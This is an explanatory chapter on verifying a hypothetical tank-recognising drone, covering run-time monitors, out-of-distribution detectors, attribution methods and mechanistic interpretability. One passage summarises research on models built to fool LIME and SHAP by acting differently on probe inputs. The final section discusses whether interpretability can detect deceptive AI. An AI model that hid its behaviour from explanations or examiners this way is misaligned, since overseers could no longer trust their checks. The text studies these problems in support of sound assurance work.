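A run-time assurance system lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual parts. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, issues commands. A monitor checks whether each command is safe, and if one isn't, a simple backup controller takes over.

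The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour can no longer stop in time when it is two feet from a wall. Engineers therefore work out the states from which the backup controller can still prevent an accident, and the monitor keeps the vehicle within them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the simplest version as a formula. The monitor predicts the state that the next command would put the vehicle in. If that state is safe, the monitor lets the command through unchanged. Otherwise it uses the backup controller's command instead.

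Suppose the drone can hover and must not cross a boundary its commander has drawn. It is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the drone covers 2 metres between checks.

1. At 43 metres from the boundary, the network's command is to continue straight ahead. The monitor predicts that the drone will be 41 metres away at the next check. It could still stop from there, so the command goes through.
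2. At 41 metres, the command is the same, but the drone would be only 39 metres away at the next check. That is too close to stop, so the monitor blocks the command.
3. The backup controller brakes at once, and the drone stops 1 metre inside the boundary.
4. The network regains control once its commands no longer lead towards the boundary.

Engineers can prove that this works whatever commands the network issues, provided that the drone brakes as the calculation assumes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't need to repeat the proof when they retrain the network. This is a major advantage for a weapon whose software changes every week. But Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller, even with run-time assurance.

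Such a system has saved a pilot's life. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force used the same principle when it let AI fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a human safety pilot. The Air Force had shown that this system worked in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the AI flights. Those flights led to a dogfight against a human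 pilot in September 2023. The chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School said that each test was no riskier than a normal F-16 flight. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

A later test on the X-62A exposed a limit of such guarantees. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gradually blends the pilot's commands with safe ones instead of switching between them. In September 2024 a human pilot tried to break the system's limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and out of forbidden airspace, but sometimes exceeded the g-force limits by a fraction of a g. The proof relied on a simplified model of the aircraft, and the real controls responded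 in a more complicated way. The drone's braking calculation has the same weakness, since a strong tailwind could carry the drone over the boundary.

### Why a monitor cannot recognise a tank

Run-time assurance suits collision and boundary limits because a short program can check them. The drone can measure its position, speed and altitude without using its image network, and physics predicts fairly well how they will change. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used run-time assurance to enforce limits on position and velocity while neural networks controlled the vehicles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier systems for driverless cars likewise mainly prevent collisions and keep cars on the road. It extends the method to whether a car can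 still complete its route, which a program can also calculate.

To prevent the drone from attacking a bus, a monitor would have to identify the vehicle as a bus. That is the network's job, and no simple verified program can do it instead. The drone has an obvious backup action, which is not to attack, although people could die if the vehicle is an enemy tank about to fire. But it lacks a trustworthy monitor to decide when to use that action. A second neural network could do the job, but engineers would have no more proof of its reliability than of the first one's. Both networks might depend on snow if they were trained on the same winter photographs.

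A monitor could still limit the damage from mistakes. It could block any attack outside the commander's area, after a set time or within 500 metres of a known hospital. This would help the drone meet the Pentagon's requirement on the time and area of attacks. But the drone could attack the wrong vehicle within those limits.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor tries to recognise when a picture is too unlike the training data for the network's answer to be trusted. Such monitors are needed because a network normally returns an answer however strange the picture is. One of the road-sign networks in the verification competition, trained on German signs, classified 96 percent of German signs correctly but only 88 percent of Belgian and 82 percent of Chinese ones, even though the testers had removed the types of sign it had never learned.

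A simple detector raises an alarm when the network's score is close to its decision threshold. It misses errors where the score is far from that threshold. Other detectors measure how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. If all the training pictures showed snow, such a detector might flag mud, but it would be less likely to flag a bus parked in the snow, because most of that picture would resemble the training pictures.

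Detectors make two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. A detector that is too sensitive raises false alarms. Even if it wrongly flags only one familiar picture in 1,000, most runs of 1,000 pictures could include a false alarm. Users may respond by switching the detector off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during work on the F-16's ground collision system, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

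Suppose a less sensitive detector stops the drone on 80 percent of runs over mud and misses the other 20 percent. With one wartime run in ten over mud, the flawless runs over snow left an upper bound of about 11 percent on the drone's overall failure rate. The detector would lower that bound to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 3 percent, if testers do not count a cancelled attack as a failure. But the drone would be of little use over mud, because the detector would stop most of its runs there.

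The miss rate is also hard to measure where it matters most. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one muddy scene in 100, testers need 299 separate muddy scenes without a miss. They could use the same scenes to test the drone's network directly. A detector is most valuable in conditions nobody thought to test, and a miss rate measured over mud is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss smoke, floodwater or a new kind of camouflage.

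## Explanations that trace a decision to its inputs

The drone's testers could discover that it depends on snow by flying it over mud. If feature attribution credited much of the network's score to the ground around a tank, they would have a good reason to try different ground. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, hoped that explanations would show testers which cues a weapon prioritises, but accepted that they would not make the weapon better at telling civilians from combatants.

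### Gradient maps

The simplest attribution measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient. A computer can calculate it for every pixel and display the results as a heat map.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an input. The toy network that illustrated formal proof took a brightness *x* between 0 and 1 and returned 0.5 − max(0, 2*x* − 1), where a positive score meant "tank". At a brightness of 0.4 the gradient is zero, which suggests that brightness doesn't matter, but raising the brightness to 0.9 lowers the score to −0.3 and flips the decision.

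Integrated Gradients is a refinement that compares the picture with a baseline, such as an all-black image. It changes the baseline gradually into the picture, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. The credits then add up to the difference between the two scores, but they depend on the baseline. For the toy network at 0.4, brightness gets no credit against a black baseline and a credit of 1.0 against a white one. (Another refinement, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture.)

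### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the network's settings. For a photograph of a tank on snow, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of patches, run the network on the altered picture and record the score. Repeat this many times.
3. Give more weight to the altered pictures that are closest to the original.
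4. Find a simple formula that roughly reproduces the recorded scores by adding up a number for each visible patch, using only a few patches.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. If the patches of snow have large positive numbers, snow raised the score for this picture. Engineers can check how closely the formula matches the network's scores, and a poor match is a warning not to rely on the formula.

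Image patches can't represent every cue. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so hiding individual patches would not reveal what the model responds to.

### Shapley values and the snow

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's score among its inputs, in a method called SHAP. Write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the features in the set *S* are present, and *n* for the number of features. The credit for feature *i* is:

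φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The formula gives the average rise in the score when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose the drone's network gives a score of 0.1 to a picture with neither a vehicle shape nor snow, 0.5 with the shape alone, 0.7 with snow alone, and 0.9 with both. There are two possible orders:

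| Order | Rise from shape | Rise from snow |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, then snow | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Snow, then shape | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Shape gets a credit of 0.3 and snow gets 0.5, which add up to the full difference of 0.8 between 0.9 and 0.1. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of assigning credits that add up has all three of these properties: the credits account for the whole score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

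The 300 clean runs did not expose this reliance because they were all over snow. If the drone attacks at scores above 0.8, it attacks a tank on snow (0.9) and leaves empty snow alone (0.7), so its record on the range is perfect. But it would ignore a tank on mud (0.5). The attribution reveals this problem without any flights over mud, but it does not give a failure rate. That rate depends on how many wartime runs are over mud and how much the score varies between muddy scenes, and the attribution is calculated without either figure.

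The credits also contain less information than the four scores. A network with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 would get the same credits, although it scores a tank on mud at 0.2 instead of 0.5. A tester who wants to know what happens over mud should look at that score directly.

Another difficulty is deciding what should replace the snow when it is removed from a photograph. SHAP typically fills the gap using a background set of other pictures, often from the training data. If all of those show snow, the program replaces snow with more snow. The score is then 0.7 without the vehicle shape and 0.9 with it, whether or not the snow is replaced, so SHAP assigns 0.2 to the shape and nothing to the snow. The explanation would miss the spurious cue for the same reason the test flights did. Engineers need background pictures of other kinds of ground to find it.

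The number of combinations also grows quickly, from four for two features to more than a million for 20 patches, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of them.

### Shortcuts that researchers have found

Attribution has exposed spurious cues. The best-known case in Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues' *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) is an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard test. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. For some horse pictures, most of the score went to the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

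They then checked this by changing the pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network with similarly good test results relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference to its decision. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the contest that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for years. The classifier that relied on the tag also recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails.

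Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a program that sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The program classified 94 percent of new messages correctly, but they used LIME to show that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

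Medical imaging has the same problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues of a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists hospital identifiers as another such cue. A scanner's influence may be spread across the whole picture, so a heat map could easily fail to show it.

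The closest documented parallel to the tank drone comes from vehicle recognition in radar images. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested it on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values to measure how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background each contributed to the classifications made by eight networks. The background's share was between 27 and 50 percent, and every network classified at least 92 percent of the test images correctly. The background's share was highest in the most accurate network, which classified 98 percent correctly.

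Lapuschkin and colleagues had confirmed their heat maps by changing the pictures, and Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did something similar on a larger scale. A network trained and tested on whole MSTAR images was right 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle and all but a narrow frame of the ground around it, and retrained the network. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 10 percent. This shows that the background contained enough information to identify most of the vehicles, though not how much the original network used it.

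A newer set of images of 40 civilian vehicles provides evidence on that point. Shaya trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on unfamiliar, cluttered ones. With whole images, they were right only 22.8 percent of the time. Removing most of the background in both training and testing raised this to 30.8 percent, because the background had been misleading the networks. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem, and it was better than Shaya's main network at naming vehicles from the background alone.

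People often illustrate this danger with an undocumented story about an army's neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects versions from several decades and finds no original source. In some versions the network recognised clouds, and in others the time of day or how the film was developed. The essay also corrects a popular story about a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained that network badly to see whether people would notice.

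### Checking whether a heat map depends on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's settings with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This erases what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. They also compared the maps of networks trained on correctly labelled pictures with those of networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

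Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every setting in the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the network. An officer shown such a map for an image of a tank would see an outline of the tank whatever the network had learned.

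Randomising the model's settings quickly scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for and against the decision, but a person could still make out the object in the explanation. The object stayed visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

Later work disputed how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures and the task. In its modified tests, networks had to rely on one of two objects in a picture, and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some purposes. Passing the test also proves little, since a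 map can change whenever the network changes and still be wrong about what the network uses.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues knew what to test once they had seen the tag. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations help a tester who starts with no suspicion. In one experiment, networks estimated the age of bones from X-rays of hands. The researchers pasted a hospital tag on the training pictures of one age group, so that a network could learn to identify that group by the tag. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other pictures changed its answer to that age group more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

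They then scored each heat map by how closely it matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. For faulty networks and pictures with the tag, maps from four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Maps for normal networks still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though those networks ignored the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it.

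When the pictures did not contain the tag, the maps did little to reveal that a network was faulty. For three of the four methods, the maps differed considerably from a normal network's, but a tester rarely has a normal copy of the same network for comparison. All the methods performed poorly when the spurious cue was a blurred background. In a separate trial with 200 people, those the researchers had not warned about spurious cues did not clearly reject the faulty networks, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

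The drone's testers would have one advantage in that all of their pictures contain the snow. But snow is spread across the picture like the blur, and a tester could easily mistake a bright patch beside the tank for noise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may detect unsuspected cues. It notes that researchers have no generally agreed way to compare explanations, and proposes a common measure.

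Looking at more maps helps, but people can still miss shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heat maps by hand and missed a second shortcut, in which a network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square. They found it only when a program grouped similar heat maps, which revealed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several distinct ways. The drone's engineers could group thousands of maps the same way and then examine one or two from each group.

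### Models built to mislead

An explanation is harder to trust if the model's supplier has something to hide. LIME and SHAP work by running a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest supplier can exploit this with a model that uses one rule for real inputs and another for altered ones.

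One study used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a model that predicted reoffending from race alone. Disguising the model made LIME rank an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test data, without changing the model's real decisions. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, and a different disguise moved race out of first place in 84 percent of cases. The disguise designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so using both methods offers some protection. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

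The army can also test the drone with real photographs instead of artificial pictures. If testers drive a tank onto mud and photograph it, nothing in the photograph shows that it is part of an inspection. Real photographs also help when the supplier is honest, because a network that has never seen a picture with grey patches may give it a meaningless score, and LIME would use that score in its explanation.

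### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the score and the average score on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on its own effect.

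A tester may want to know whether small changes in a feature would affect the score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the current picture and any credit, there is a model with both. Two models can therefore get the same credit for a feature even if only one of them responds to it, so no rule based on the credits alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule is certain to catch at least 80 percent of the models that depend on a feature, it must also raise a false alarm at least 80 percent of the time for some models that don't.

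The theorem applies only when the feature can vary around its current value, the baseline includes values outside that range, and the tester knows nothing else about the model. The possible models must also include some that behave one way nearby and differently further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but purely linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

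The guarantee concerns the worst case, and real training may seldom produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, which seldom matter much by themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about a cue like snow, which covers half the picture.

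Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change. The drone's engineers could paste the same tanks onto mud, sand and grass and record the scores. They would need an attribution only to suggest that they vary the ground, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues used theirs. A report by FOI, Sweden's defence research agency, summarised in We Count's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found explanation techniques useful mainly to developers looking for bugs. It called for more research on whether they can help to show that a military system complies with the law.

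### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. In Slack and colleagues' summary of her argument, an explanation added afterwards may not be faithful to the model and presents correlations rather than the model's actual computation.

Readable models work well for some kinds of control, where there are few inputs and each has a meaning. Examples are the braking rule in the drone's backup controller and the close-in gun's targeting rule.

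Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing. One approach is to use a network in which each patch's contribution can be read. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes such a network, HiT, and applies the randomisation test to it. The maps of the patches' contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the network's settings, which they took as evidence that the maps show what the model uses.

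In the simplest version of this idea, a network would score each patch separately and add up the scores. The credit given to each patch would be exact, and engineers would see that patches of snow raised the total. But the network could not use relations between patches, such as a gun barrel joined to a turret, which might make it worse at recognising tanks. Engineers still would not know what the network had recognised within a patch.

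Engineers could also train separate networks to detect a turret, a gun and tracks, and combine their answers with a written rule. People could read the rule, but the turret detector might have learned to look for dark shapes on a white background. A readable model makes some spurious cues much easier to notice, but engineers would still have to test it to find out how often it fails.

### What a clean attribution supports

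Suppose the engineers retrain the drone's network on pictures of mud, sand and grass, and the new heat maps highlight only the tanks. If the method passes the randomisation tests and the background pictures include several kinds of ground, the maps are some evidence that the network no longer relies on snow in the pictures the engineers examined. The evidence would be stronger if moving the same tanks from snow to mud barely changed the score. How much it should count towards approving the drone depends on the wider argument about the drone's safety.

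The maps do not rule out other shortcuts. If one decision in 100 depends on another spurious cue, engineers would have to examine 299 randomly chosen pictures for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such decision, and they would then have to recognise the cue. If they retrained the network again, they would also need new maps, because the old ones describe the previous version.

Clean maps also don't show that the network correctly identifies the objects it focuses on. A plywood tank has a turret too, and a drone whose network relies entirely on turrets would attack it. Shaya also found that networks trained on radar images from one viewing angle correctly classified at least 82 percent of new images from that angle, but on average only about 58 percent when the angle changed by 15 degrees. The drone's network could likewise focus on the tank in every picture and still misidentify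 it when the drone flew higher than it had in its tests.

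## Explanations from a model's internals and from its own words

A heat map can show that the drone's score depends on the ground around a tank, but not how the network processes that part of the picture. To get from the picture to the score, the network computes several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. Most of this research is on language models, though the main techniques also apply to image networks.

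### Finding features

The simplest tool is a probe. To look for snow, engineers run the network on a few thousand photographs, some with snow and some without, and record the activations at one layer. They fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that uses those activations to predict whether a photograph contains snow. If the formula also works on new photographs, that layer holds information about snow. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works.

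A probe finds only what engineers think to look for. It can also find information that the network never uses. For example, snow is obvious in a photograph, so a probe could well detect it in a network whose score does not depend on the ground.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of things to look for. They address the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so reading units one by one reveals little. An autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, *h*, as a much longer list of features, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

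*f* = φ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt version of *h*, and φ is a function that leaves most features at zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping few features active at once. A program then labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it. For the drone, engineers might find features for tracks and gun barrels, and one for snow that nobody had thought to probe for.

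A transcoder is similar but imitates what a layer does to its input. Researchers can replace the parts of a network that are hardest to interpret with transcoders, then trace how the active features affect one another and lead to the output. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. For the drone, it might show "snow" and "dark shape" both raising the score for one picture.

Such a graph describes the substitute parts, which may not behave like the originals. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much these explanations change when a sentence is altered slightly, using five families of openly available language models. In their main example, a minor paraphrase of a sentence about growing a pathogen culture changed its strongest features to ones about workplace culture. For GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left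 roughly 8 of the 20 strongest features in place at the worst-affected layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2. GPT-2's transcoder kept about 16 after a one-word change.

Some of this instability comes from the models, since one-word changes altered GPT-2's next-word prediction 21 percent of the time. Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder to stay close to the model under such changes. That cut their upper bound on the error by about 90 percent, but they could still guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features. An engineer who finds a "snow" feature inactive for one picture therefore can't assume that it will stay inactive for a slightly different one.

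### Changing the network from the inside

A feature can correlate with a high score without causing it. If all the photographs of tanks come from winter exercises, the "snow" feature will be active whenever the score is high. But the network might be responding to the long shadows cast by the winter sun, in which case the "snow" feature does not affect the score.

Engineers can separate the two by intervening. They run the network on a picture of a tank on mud, which scores 0.5, then run it again on the same picture with the "snow" feature set to the value it has in a snowy photograph. If the score rises to 0.9, the feature raised it, because it was the only thing they changed. They can also switch the feature off for a picture of a tank on snow and check whether the score drops.

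Pasting the tank onto a muddy background is also an intervention, but it changes brightness, contrast and shadows at once. Changing one feature is more precise, but it can put the network into a state that no real photograph would produce. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that critics raise this objection to the common practice of setting activations to zero.

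Researchers use interventions to find circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. They let the suspected circuit run normally, hold everything else at fixed values and check whether the output stays the same. If it does, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but it may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues describe a six-component toy network that returns its second input. One component can do this alone, and so can a pair of other components. Two teams could therefore find circuits that both pass the test but share no components, and the behaviour might continue after an engineer removed one of them.

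Circuits that researchers find by checking sample inputs are also fragile. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on image networks, tiny changes to a picture made such circuits disagree with the full network. The team therefore used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, to run a circuit and the network side by side and prove that their outputs stay close for every picture in a small range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words in its input. These proofs show that an explanation holds for more than one input but, like proofs of local robustness, they cover only small changes.

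### What the unexplained part can hide

Researchers often grade an explanation by an average, such as how much of the network's performance remains when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. An explanation can score well on this measure and still miss what happens on rare inputs. Suppose a set of features reproduces the drone's network perfectly on 999 of every 1,000 pictures and fails on the other, for an average of 99.9 percent. If 100 drones took 1,000 pictures each, the explanation wouldn't cover 100 of those pictures, and a mechanism that mistakes buses for tanks might be active only on those 100.

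Engineers could search for such a mechanism by running the network on more pictures, but that is more testing, with the usual drawbacks. To do better than testing, an explanation has to show that the unexplained part can do only a limited amount of harm.

### An explanation turned into a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such a limit for a very simple task. The researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could test them all and knew the models' true accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

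They worked out how one model did the task and then confirmed that the others did it the same way. Each model has one attention head, which gives every number in the input a weight. Adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times the weight of 47. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates. The rest of the model has very little effect.

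A proof in this method consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's settings, and the argument shows that this minimum is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whichever model the program is run on. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. An explanation shortens the proof by showing which cases the program can skip or treat together. The program assumes the worst possible result for anything the explanation doesn't cover, so the minimum allows for rare failures there.

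| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the explanation to skip most of those as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but combine the worst cases carelessly | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

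The shorter proofs lose much more because they examine parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each, even when the worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part contributes *y* and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but adding the two minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by separating out whatever mostly depends on the shared quantity and treating it as one part. This raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

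They tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that followed the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) emphasises that the method can therefore also be used to grade explanations. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, a safeguard that heat maps lack.

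The main obstacle to using this method on larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The explanation of each part is slightly off, and what it misses looks like noise. In a real network these small errors may largely cancel out, but the program's guarantee must hold even if they add up in the worst possible way. An error of 0.001 that doubled at each of ten layers would grow to about 1. Even in these one-layer models, when the researchers simplified three sets of settings separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

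For the tank drone, compact proofs also face the specification problem that limits other formal proofs. In the toy task, the researchers could list every input and calculate the right answer for each, but nobody can do that for the pictures a drone might take in a war.

Later work has extended the method to other toy tasks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied models that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. These models contain a type of layer that Gross and colleagues had left out. Yip and colleagues found that this layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit, and they used this to put an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

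Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams about how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either team's explanation. With their own explanation, they guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained, and checking the guarantee took a third as long as trying every input. For the other 55 percent, evidently either the explanation was incomplete or the proof was too crude.

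People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. On a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

Another approach is to estimate, without certainty, how a network will typically behave instead of assuming the worst. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the probability of outputs that are too rare to find by random sampling. Searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, though both beat random sampling. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work,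 has since found a method that needs no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this method beats sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights. If it can be extended to trained networks, engineers might be able to estimate how often a drone makes a very rare mistake without waiting for one.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

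Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and among the more hopeful about interpretability, argues that AI is missing from many safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability could help. Developers now discover the tricks that get round a model's restrictions only by trying them. Looking inside the model might let them block all such tricks systematically. Some people go further and argue that a deceptive AI could tell examiners whatever they wanted to hear, but that faking its internal workings would be much harder.

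Nanda used to accept that argument but now thinks it holds tests of behaviour to a strict standard while excusing interpretability from the same standard (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check them against. Proving absence is especially hard, and Nanda asks how researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model can know they didn't just miss it.

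Nanda was writing about AI far more capable than people, and suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. The difficulty of proving absence also applies to a tank drone, even though it doesn't try to deceive its examiners. If switching off a "snow" feature makes the score collapse, engineers have found a fault. If they find no such feature, the network may not depend on snow, or it may represent snow in a way that their autoencoder missed. A claim of reliability depends much more on finding no fault than on finding one.

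One reader of Nanda's essay proposed a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only the part they understood. The drone would use that part as a new network, which testers could test like any other. The proposal is sensible but a long way off. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they cover.

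A third reader pointed to a probe that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. Nanda replied that it would be shocking if probes could exceed 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new models. Even at 99 percent, most alarms would be false when faults are rare. If one decision in 10,000 is faulty and a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of sound decisions, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real fault.

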